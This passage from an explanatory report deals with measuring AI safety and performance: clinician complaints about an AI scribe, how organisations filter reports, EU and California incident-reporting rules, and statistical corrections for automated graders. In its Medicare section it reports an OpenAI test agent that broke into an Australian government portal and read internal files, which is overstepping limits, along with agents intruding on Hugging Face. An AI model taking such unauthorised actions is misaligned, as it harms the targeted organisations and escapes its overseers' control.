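Dai and colleagues removed 77 comments that were not about safety and used software to sort the remaining 390 into eight groups by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication, including wrong names and doses. Another 37 comments were about mix-ups such as attributing a statement to the wrong person. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented a great deal. A dashboard that ranked problems by number of comments would have listed sleep medicine among the scribe's main weaknesses. Counting how many doctors raised each problem would be an obvious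 safeguard, although the researchers' own simple correction for heavy users did not work.

The software also set aside 148 of the 467 comments as "noise" on its first run, although they clearly included safety concerns. An organisation that relied on that run would have lost almost a third of its reports before any manager saw them. The groups became clearer only after the researchers removed the unrelated comments and ran the software again.

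The hospital system also surveyed doctors who used scribes from several suppliers, and 279 of them wrote comments. Some again described invented diagnoses or wrong medication details, but others said the scribe prevented typing errors and captured more of the consultation. The comments in the app contain little of this praise, since people rarely submit feedback when a note is fine.

Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist, and make no claim about how common those problems are. That seems the right way to use the comments. Seventy-two complaints about medication are a good reason to compare a random sample of notes with what doctors prescribed, which could show how often the notes contain medication errors.

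### How organisations filter bad news

After someone sends a report, other people decide whether it goes further. If staff raise 80 concerns and each of three layers of management passes on half of what it receives, the board receives 10. If managers hold back the most embarrassing concerns, those 10 will also be milder than the original 80.

The best evidence on how this happens comes from English hospitals and is mostly not about AI. At Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, oversight bodies failed for years to correct poor care. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in 2013. Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015) write in *Beyond metrics?* that the inquiry linked the failure to hospital leaders' preference for information that reflected well on the hospital and their tendency to discount the rest. "Statistics and reports were preferred to patient experience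 data," the inquiry found. It recommended that hospitals pay attention to the stories in complaints as well as their number.

Researchers who studied the culture of the English health service after the scandal distinguished *problem-sensing* from *comfort-seeking*. Problem-sensing leaders look for weaknesses, including ones nobody has measured, while comfort-seeking leaders look for evidence that all is well. Both may use the same dashboard. A software company that reads its users' complaints only to find reasons to dismiss them is comfort-seeking, even if it runs many tests.

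Martin and his co-authors studied how leaders use *soft intelligence*, their term for seeking out and interpreting information that is hard to count, such as a nurse's remark or a patient's story. They analysed interviews from 2011 with 107 people, mostly senior, who worked on the quality and safety of care. Most valued such information. One chief executive said that what happens on wards from day to day tends to be "very invisible". A deputy director who loved dashboards worried that they were getting so big that something would get lost.

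But leaders found soft information hard to trust, because a complaint could be a one-off or reflect the person complaining more than the care. Patients could also be too forgiving, since many had no idea what good care looked like. One manager said that two-thirds of the patients on a ward for elderly people had some dementia and were never going to complain.

Leaders dealt with this uncertainty in three ways. Some waited until they had heard the same thing from several people. Others checked soft information against formal measures. Still others used stories to illustrate the formal measures, for example in a presentation. Martin and colleagues argue that all three approaches can lose what made the information valuable.

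If a manager waits for five similar reports before acting, and staff report 10% of failures, about 50 failures will happen first. That may be acceptable for minor faults, such as clumsy wording in a medical note, but it is dangerous for serious ones, such as a wrong dose. Aggregated individual reporting has the same weakness unless its organisers also investigate single reports of severe harm.

Checking a complaint against a formal measure works only if the measure could have detected the fault. For example, Hyperscribe's technical monitoring could not have confirmed the complaint that a note contained another person's psychiatric history.

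The interviews show what leaders said they did, which may differ from what they did. The Stafford inquiry was in the news that year, so it was easy to praise listening to staff. Keen, Nicklin and colleagues (2018) provide a useful check in *From embracing to managing risks* because they watched people at work. They spent 111.5 hours in board-level and management meetings and 72 hours on wards at four English hospitals, conducted 86 interviews, and examined board papers from 2013 to 2016.

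The findings are mostly positive. In April 2013 the board quality committees at three of the hospitals received one or two pages of routine safety data. By October 2016 all four received detailed reports, typically 60 to 100 pages. Board members used the figures to challenge executives, for instance by asking how they would measure a promised improvement. The hospitals still gathered information informally alongside the extra data. Many managers introduced new ways of hearing from staff, such as weekly meetings with the chief nurse and medical director, and board members regularly visited wards.

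Ward staff also kept passing on information that wasn't in the data. At one hospital, the nurses' printed handover sheet gave each patient's early-warning score, calculated from signs such as blood pressure. Nurses still told each other when, for example, a patient's scores were fine but he said he didn't feel well.

This is evidence that dashboards do not inevitably stop managers from listening to frontline staff. It is less clear how far this applies elsewhere, because the researchers chose only hospitals that had real-time ward systems or planned to install them, and that were willing to take part. They could not measure whether patients did better, and they did not trace individual concerns from the ward to the board. Keen and colleagues also reported that, at one hospital, the head of the data team said staff spent 18 of their 20 working days a month verifying data. Hospitals collected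 much of their data for national bodies, which left less time for data that might have helped them redesign unsafe work.

There seems to be no comparable study of how reports travel inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment for companies to assign responsibility for four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". An outsider can check a list of responsibilities fairly easily, but Stafford also had formal systems of oversight, so such a list may not show whether reports are acted on.

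### What must developers report, and who sees it?

Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep private. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the rules.

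The starting date has caused some confusion. Reference pages such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still give 2 August 2026, the original date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems and left alone any date that it did not specifically address. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not mention Article 73, so the article may formally have applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system, and without them the duty has nothing to apply to. That is probably why Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for reporting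 as well:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which Annex I covers

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This requirement does not seem to have given the Commission a complete picture. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The request does not show that either company broke the law, since many incidents may fall below the threshold for reporting. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding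 duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering only three kinds of incident. The first is death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

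Neither law gives the public access to individual reports. The EU Act sends them to authorities without requiring publication, while SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Anonymity may encourage companies to report more fully, since their reports won't become headlines. But if a summary showed six incidents one year and twelve the next, the counts alone wouldn't give a rate, as with NHTSA's crash reports. Without company names, readers also can't tell whether one company had begun to search its logs more carefully, and can't check a developer's dashboard against its own incidents. The Office could add context without naming anyone, such as how each incident came to light and how long the developer took to find it.

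### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows how long each step can take. In June, OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent without its public models' usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent had read internal program files and settings.

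Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
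| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public | 97 |

The longest delay came before anyone noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while searching back through billions of test and training runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology company. Services Australia's own systems had not flagged it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

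OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports its explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". The hospital leaders who waited for a pattern gave much the same reason, which has some merit because a false alarm wastes other people's time. But the agency could not protect its portal while it waited, and a company with bad news to deliver has an obvious incentive to keep checking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the breach did not come up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon's later concession that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

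The report was then delayed again inside the government. OpenAI had emailed it to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found, which sounds more like a routine tip than an admission of a break-in, though it did list what the model had read. Nobody at the agency saw it for nearly 36 hours, and it took about nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia had also been slow to deal with its own data breaches. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an official audit, unrelated to AI, which found that the agency had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

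Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI has said it would welcome this. A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had 15 days from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts with discovery, as those in SB 53 do, would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The breach probably would not have met SB 53's definition either, since nobody was killed or injured. To shorten that first stage, lawmakers would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, or at least to search the records regularly.

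Delays of this length also distort any chart of incidents over time. A chart drawn on 1 August 2026 would have shown no Medicare breach in June, and recent months will usually look safer than they were until late discoveries come in. If past delays are a good guide, publishers can correct for this:

expected final count = incidents known so far ÷ share usually known by this point

As an invented example, if a company knows of 6 incidents from the last quarter and 40% of incidents usually come to light this quickly, the eventual total would be about 15. A dashboard should at least record when each incident happened and when somebody discovered it.

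OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It could ask them whether they had already noticed. If 10 out of 100 had, that would suggest organisations detect only about a tenth of such intrusions without help. Their records might also contain intrusions that OpenAI's search missed, and someone could compare the two lists to estimate how many incidents neither side has found.

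## How can a central score be corrected with a sample from the field?

Comparing two lists of failures gives a rough estimate of how many nobody reported. An organisation that wants to check its dashboard's success rate can do better, because it can pick cases at random and have experts judge them. The work has five steps:

1. Make sure that the dashboard and the field figures cover the same version of the system, period, unit, denominator and definition of success.
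2. Draw a random sample of cases from actual use.
3. Have experts judge those cases, or measure them in some other trusted way.
4. Use the differences between the experts' verdicts and the dashboard's to correct the dashboard's score.
5. Report the margin of error and any part of the gap that nobody can explain.

### Matching definitions with a bridge table

US employment statistics are a good model for the first step. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* explains why the US government publishes two monthly employment figures. The household survey counts people with jobs and the payroll survey counts jobs, so someone with two jobs counts once in the first and twice in the second. The household survey also includes farm workers, many self-employed people and people on unpaid leave. To compare the two, the Bureau starts with the household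 figure, subtracts the groups the payroll survey leaves out, and adds the number of people with more than one job.

Matching the definitions may close only a small part of a gap. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household and payroll survey employment*, employment rose by 312,000 in the payroll survey between November and December 2018 but by only 142,000 in the household survey. Adjusting the household figure to match the payroll definitions raised the increase to 180,000, which closed 38,000 of the 170,000 gap. The rest could easily be due to chance, because the Bureau's current guidance is that a monthly change in the household survey needs to be about 600,000 to be statistically significant.

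An AI team can use a *bridge table*, which starts with one figure and makes one change at a time until it reaches the other. In this invented example, a dashboard shows a 91% success rate for a customer-service assistant, while branch staff counted 59% in June.

| Step | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard figure for April to June | 91% | |
| Keep only June, when a new version was running | 89% | −2 |
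| Count whole cases instead of single replies | 86% | −3 |
| Count abandoned cases as failures | 82% | −4 |
| Replace the automated grader's definition of success with the experts' | 62% | −20 |
| Unexplained | 59% | −3 |

The company can make the first three changes from its own logs, but it needs experts for the fourth. The size of each item depends partly on the order of the steps, so the items are not exact measures of how much each change contributes. For example, counting abandoned cases as failures lowers the score by 4 points under the grader's definition, but would lower it by only 3 under the experts', because they accept fewer of the other cases.

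The unexplained 3 points should stay in the table, since the staff's count may be wrong too. Similarly, the Bureau replaces a survey-based payroll estimate once a year with a count that comes mainly from tax records, and it describes the difference as one between two counts that each have errors. This is more precise than treating the difference as the survey's error, as people often do.

### Correcting the grader

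The 20 points in the table come from a method called *prediction-powered inference*. For each case, let S be 1 if the grader passes it and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the experts would accept it and 0 if not. Since Y equals S + (Y − S) in every case, the averages are also equal:

true success rate = mean of S over all cases + mean of (Y − S) over all cases

The company knows the first mean because the grader scores every case. It can estimate the second from a random sample:

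corrected rate = mean of S over all cases + mean of (Y − S) in the sample

In the invented example, the grader passes 82% of 10,000 cases. The experts and the grader then both judge a separate random sample of 200.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 116 | 44 | 160 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Y − S is −1 in 44 cases, +1 in 4 and 0 in the other 152, so its mean is (4 − 44) ÷ 200, or −20 percentage points. Adding this to 82% gives a corrected rate of 62%.

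The same result follows if the company starts with the experts' 60% acceptance rate in the sample. The grader passed 80% of the sample but 82% of all cases, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than usual, so the method adds 2 points to reach 62%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the grader's bias cancels because its average in the sample and its average over all cases estimate the same quantity. A generous grader therefore doesn't distort the result if it is equally generous in the sample and across all cases.

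Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which determines the margin of error:

variance of corrected rate = variance of (Y − S) ÷ 200 + variance of S ÷ 10,000

The variance of Y − S is 48/200 − 0.2² = 0.20, and the variance of S is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. The corrected score therefore has a variance of about 0.00101, and 1.96 times the square root of that gives a 95% margin of about 6 points. The experts' verdicts alone, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, would give an estimate of 60%, plus or minus about 7 points.

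### When does the grader add precision?

In this example, the grader's 10,000 scores add only as much precision as about 36 more expert reviews would. The grader disagrees with the experts in 24% of cases, so the difference between their verdicts varies almost as much as the experts' verdicts do. Running the grader on a million cases would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of 200.

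The gain is large when the grader and the experts nearly always agree. If the grader had wrongly passed only 8 of the 200 cases and wrongly failed 4, the margin would have been about 3.5 points. Without the grader, the company would have needed about 750 expert reviews to match that. With numerical scores, even a badly biased grader can be useful if its bias is consistent. If it always scored exactly two points too high on a ten-point scale, a few expert scores would be enough to correct all of its scores.

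A grader can also make the estimate worse. If it tossed a coin for each case, the margin would be almost 10 points, compared with 7 for the experts alone. A tuned version of the method, PPI++, reduces this risk by giving the grader a weight, λ:

corrected rate = experts' rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate over all cases − grader's rate in sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. The best weight in the example is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 61%, plus or minus 5.9 points.

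The *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which is older, uses the grader's two error rates instead. The grader passes 96.7% of the cases that experts accept (its sensitivity) and fails 45% of those they reject (its specificity):

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is (0.82 + 0.45 − 1) ÷ (0.967 + 0.45 − 1), or about 65%, plus or minus about 11 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect.

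### How well do the corrections work on real evaluations?

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, kept a random 10% of the votes and hid the rest. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, judged the same answers. The researchers repeated the split 1,000 times and checked how often each method's 90% confidence interval contained the true win rate.

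Without correction, the interval never contained the true rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. With the tuned method, the interval contained the true rate close to 90% of the time for each of the six. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for the untuned version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

However, the published comparison omits the obvious alternative, an estimate from only the votes the researchers kept. The usual formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes. So although the correction removed the judges' bias, it does not seem to have added any precision. The true win rates were all between 45% and 52%, so none of these intervals would have been narrow enough to show which model people preferred.

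Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, compared the methods with using human labels alone, on public data about human preferences and correct answers. With 100 labels, the untuned correction was far worse than using the labels alone. On the preference data, its mean squared error was 0.495, about 350 times the 0.0014 from labels alone. Some graders' scores were on a very different scale from the outcomes, so the differences between scores and labels varied enormously.

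The researchers then used the labelled cases to rescale the scores before applying the correction. This brought the error below that of labels alone, by 2.4% on preferences and 9.8% on correctness. Labelling only two or three more cases would achieve the same 2.4% reduction. Even with 400 labels, the rescaled method identified the best model in only 64.6% of trials on the preference data.

The correction can matter more when a grader's bias differs between two systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing feature improves an application's answers. An automated grader finds no measurable effect, but it favours long answers and the feature makes answers shorter. The student labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them, and scores corrected with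 these labels show that the feature helps. Subtracting the same number of points from both versions' scores would not have corrected the comparison.

With few labels, the reported uncertainty may be too small. In van der Laan and van der Laan's simulations with 20 labels, one rescaling method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 81% to 87% of the time.

### Biased samples and fallible experts

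The correction requires a random sample of cases, and cases that lead to complaints are not a random sample. In an invented example, 5% of cases lead to a complaint, and experts review 100 cases with complaints and 100 without. They find that the grader overstates the success rate by 60 points in the first group and 18 in the second. Pooling the 200 reviews gives a correction of −39 points and a success rate of 43%. Weighting each group by its share of all cases gives a correction of about −20 points (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 18) and a success rate of 62%. A company can therefore review extra complaints if it knows each group's share of all cases and samples at random within each group.

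Correction is harder when reviewers choose what to judge. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of crowdworkers who decline to rate highly sensitive content. Its method combines a model that predicts human ratings with weights that correct for who rated what, and it works if either one is good enough. In tests on three datasets with simulated raters, it had less bias than the alternatives. But if nobody rates a certain kind of content, the method relies on guesses about it.

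*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) favours a correction based on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and claims that it stays unbiased when the labelled sample differs from the test data. That can be true when the sample contains too many failures, but only if the grader recognises success and failure as well in the sample as it does elsewhere. A sample full of obvious failures would make the grader look better at spotting failure than it is. If the sample is random, the company loses precision by using this method and doesn't need its protection against an unrepresentative sample.

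Statistically correcting the grader cannot fix the experts' own mistakes, because the corrected score only estimates how often these experts would accept an answer. If they accepted every good answer but missed the fault in a quarter of the bad ones, a corrected rate of 62% would mean a true rate of about 49%, well outside the 6-point margin. Even qualified reviewers can depart from an earlier decision, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged. Having two experts judge some of the cases independently would reveal disagreements, but not mistakes that both make. To find those, the company needs later outcomes, such as whether the customer had to come back.

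### What if the score changes after an update?

A dashboard's score can fall because the company changed its product or because the grader's supplier changed the grader without telling anyone. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these causes with a fixed set of old answers, called *anchors*, that people have already labelled. The current grader rescores the anchors at regular intervals. Since the answers and labels never change, a lasting change in the anchors' scores must come from the grader.

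Suppose the dashboard score falls from 82% to 76%, and the grader now passes 148 of 200 anchors instead of 160. The grader's pass rate on the anchors has also dropped by 6 points, so the product may be as good as before. If the grader still passed 160 anchors, the company should look for a change in the product or in customers' requests.

Li tested the method on streams of recorded answers. When one Gemini model replaced another as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, which also set off a false alarm about the product, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Repeating a significance test as each new score arrives, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Even 27 independent tests at the 5% level would have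 a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

But if both alarms go off at about the same time, the method attributes the problem to the grader, so the company could miss a real fault in the product. The anchors are also old answers, so their scores won't change if a new version of the product writes in a style that the grader overrates. The 20-point correction from June may therefore be wrong in July, and the company needs new expert labels after every major update.

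Frequent checks don't have to require many human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from a model. In its tests on question answering, adding the model's labels significantly shortened the time before an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates, as a better grader does.

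### Reweighting tests to the deployment mix

A buyer that has not yet deployed a system has no field sample, but may know roughly what its staff will use the system for. It can then standardise the central score, using its expected mix of uses as the weights, as in this invented example.

| Task | Test items | Score | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 800 | 90% | 80% | 20% |
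| Writing | 150 | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| Data entry | 50 | 50% | 5% | 30% |

The average over the test items is 85%, but the deployment-weighted score is 68% (0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 50). The weighted score is more relevant, but its margin of error is about 6 points instead of 2, because 50 data-entry items now determine 30% of the score.

Reweighting assumes that the system does as well on each type of task in use as it did in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption in its own deployment-weighted scores. If staff describe coding problems less clearly than the test does, the 90% is wrong however it is weighted. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights individual prompts instead of broad categories to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark. It assumes that, for a given model and scoring method,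 only the mix of prompts affects the score. That may be reasonable between two benchmarks, but in OpenAI's deployment simulation, differences in the software environment caused the largest errors.

The buyer's own logs are the best source of weights. A buyer without logs can use published data such as the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies sampled Claude conversations by type of work. The choice of sample matters because Anthropic's Claude.ai data cover consumers, while its API data mostly cover businesses (Anthropic, 2026). The weights also go out of date. Anthropic measured usage in November 2025 and February 2026, and has published monthly figures since June 2026.

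Anthropic did a similar calculation to estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform. It weighted the tasks that appear in Claude's usage by their importance in the job and by Claude's success rate. The success rates come from asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, so they are an automated grader's scores. Expert reviews of a random sample could correct them.

A different set of users can produce very different weights. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) classified about 790,000 work-related chats from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Among the occupations that use AI most, its index gives the greatest weight to the arts, while Anthropic's gives it to computing. In the invented table, swapping the shares for coding and writing would raise the score from 68% to 74%. A buyer who has to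 borrow weights should try more than one set.

Usage shares are not always the right weights. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, also weights results by how long a person would take and by an estimated price for each task. A system that completes a five-minute task and fails a five-hour one has succeeded at half the tasks but saved less than 2% of the time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing deployment-weighted scores for a few typical settings, along with a measure of how much results vary between tasks.

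### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting cannot correct for a task that nobody has tested, because the task has no score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 benchmarks of AI agents to a US government database of occupations and found that together they covered only 56.5% of its categories of work. Management accounted for 1.4% of the test examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are digital.

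A buyer can at least calculate how much an untested area could matter. If the tested tasks make up 70% of use and the system succeeds on 80% of them, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how it performs on the remaining 30%. Reporting only the 80% would hide this uncertainty.

Usage data can also underestimate what a new user will need. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared actual use of Claude with two sets of predictions about which tasks AI could speed up. In every major group of occupations, the share of tasks that AI was predicted to speed up was larger than the share with significant use. Weights based on current usage give little importance to work that people have not yet tried to do with AI, which may be the work the buyer has in mind.

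People also change how they use a system once they have it. PPC Land reports Anthropic's finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after allowing for the task, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. If users improve with practice, success rates will rise even if the model and the mix of tasks stay the same. But users who come to trust the system may also give it harder work, which would lower success rates. The buyer can't predict the net effect from the original test results, so it should draw a random sample of real cases soon after deployment and another once people are used to the system.

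## When should conflicting reports be combined, and when should they be shown apart?

A sample of cases from deployment can correct a dashboard's score for a whole organisation. But a company's sites may still report different results, and head office must then decide whether to publish an average, adjust the figures until they agree, or show them side by side. The right choice depends on why the results differ. An average works well when the differences are mostly due to chance, but otherwise it can hide the most useful information.

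### Do the sites differ by more than chance?

Suppose five sites measure how much working time an AI assistant saves. They report 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 11%, each with a standard error of 1 point, so chance would rarely move a result by more than about 2 points. The average is 5%, but the results differ by more than chance would usually explain. Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine clinical trials in a *meta-analysis*, and their measures of heterogeneity also work for sites.

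*Cochran's Q* adds up the squared distances from the average, in units of standard error:

Q = (y₁ − M)² ÷ SE₁² + … + (yₖ − M)² ÷ SEₖ²

Here y₁ to yₖ are the results from k sites, SE is each result's standard error, and M is the average, weighted toward the more precise results. In the example, Q is 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36 = 50. If all five sites had the same true saving, Q would average about k − 1 = 4, and a value of 50 or more would occur by chance less than once in a billion times.

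A small Q is harder to interpret. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviewers, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that the test often misses real differences when there are few studies. A company that finds "no significant difference" between four sites therefore can't conclude that the assistant works equally well at all of them. They add that with many studies, the test can detect differences too small to matter.

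*I-squared* (I²) is the share of the variation that chance does not explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q = (50 − 4) ÷ 50 = 92%

I² doesn't measure how far apart the sites are, though people often read it that way. If the five sites had reported 4.7%, 4.8%, 4.9%, 5.0% and 5.6%, each with a standard error of 0.1, I² would also be 92%, and few managers would care about the differences.

The *between-site variance*, τ², measures how far apart the true savings are. When all the standard errors are equal, it is the variance of the results minus the variance due to chance. Here that is 50 ÷ 4 − 1, or 11.5. Its square root, 3.4 points, is the standard deviation of the true savings.

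Someone at a sixth site will want to know what to expect there. A *prediction interval* gives a range for the true result at a new site that resembles the others:

prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

SE(M) is the standard error of the average, and its square here is (11.5 + 1) ÷ 5, or 2.5. The multiplier t, which is 3.18 here, allows for the small number of sites. The interval is 5 ± 3.18 × √(11.5 + 2.5), or about −7% to 17%, so the assistant could slow a new site down.

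| What the 95% interval describes | Interval |
|---|---|
| The average, if all five sites have the same true saving | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| The average over sites like these, whose true savings differ | 0.6% to 9.4% |
| The true saving at one new site | −7% to 17% |

A dashboard that showed "5%, plus or minus 0.9" would be correct only if the assumption in the first row were true, and the value of Q shows that it is not.

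More measurements at the same five sites would hardly narrow the last interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between sites. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a similar example from testing, in which an AI agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds 48% of the time. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks raises it to about 14.

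### How far to trust the prediction interval

No site in the example reported a slowdown. The interval extends below zero because the formula assumes that true savings follow a bell curve, so the site with an unusually high saving of 11% widens the interval in both directions. Without that site, the average is 3.5%, I² is 40% and the interval runs from about −1% to 8%.

The company should therefore find out why the 11% site differs before it publishes any interval. Staff there may do different work, or they may have measured time differently. Deeks and colleagues advise against dropping a result just because it stands out, since anyone can find something unusual about any study afterwards. They recommend reporting the analysis with and without it.

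Statisticians also disagree about the multiplier. The value of 3.18 comes from a formula based on k − 2. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that this formula has no convincing theoretical basis. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1, which narrows the interval to about −5% to 15%. Mátrai and colleagues found a more serious problem when they simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. With few studies, a 95% interval usually covers nearly all the true effects but sometimes covers far fewer, and only the average coverage over many such intervals is close to 95%. Five sites is about the minimum for which Deeks and colleagues encourage using a prediction interval.

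A manager may find a proportion easier to use than an interval. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose also reporting the share of comparable settings in which a treatment would help or harm. In the example, a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.4 puts about 7% of sites below zero. That figure roughly doubles after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the curve from only five sites.

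### Partial pooling

Head office may also want the best estimate for each site it has measured. It could use each site's own result, or give every site the average. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each result towards the average, and moves uncertain results further:

estimate for a site = M + τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²) × (site's result − M)

For the 11% site, this gives 5 + (11.5 ÷ 12.5) × 6, or about 10.5%. The 2% site moves up to about 2.2%. Both estimates stay close to the original measurements because the sites differ much more than chance would explain, so each site's own measurement is the best guide to it. If the 11% site had measured so few people that its standard error was 3, with the average and τ² unchanged, its estimate would have fallen to about 8.4%.

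Partial pooling is most useful for dashboards with many small groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that dividing a budget for expert labels among many groups leaves each group with few labels and an imprecise score. It borrows a solution from official surveys, which use statistical models to estimate figures for small areas from the whole sample. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to benchmarks. In a simulation, two AI models differed in ability, but the usual interval for the difference ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points, which includes zero, so it failed to show that difference. One of the three tasks had few questions, and a statistical model with partial pooling reduced the effect of that task's noise.

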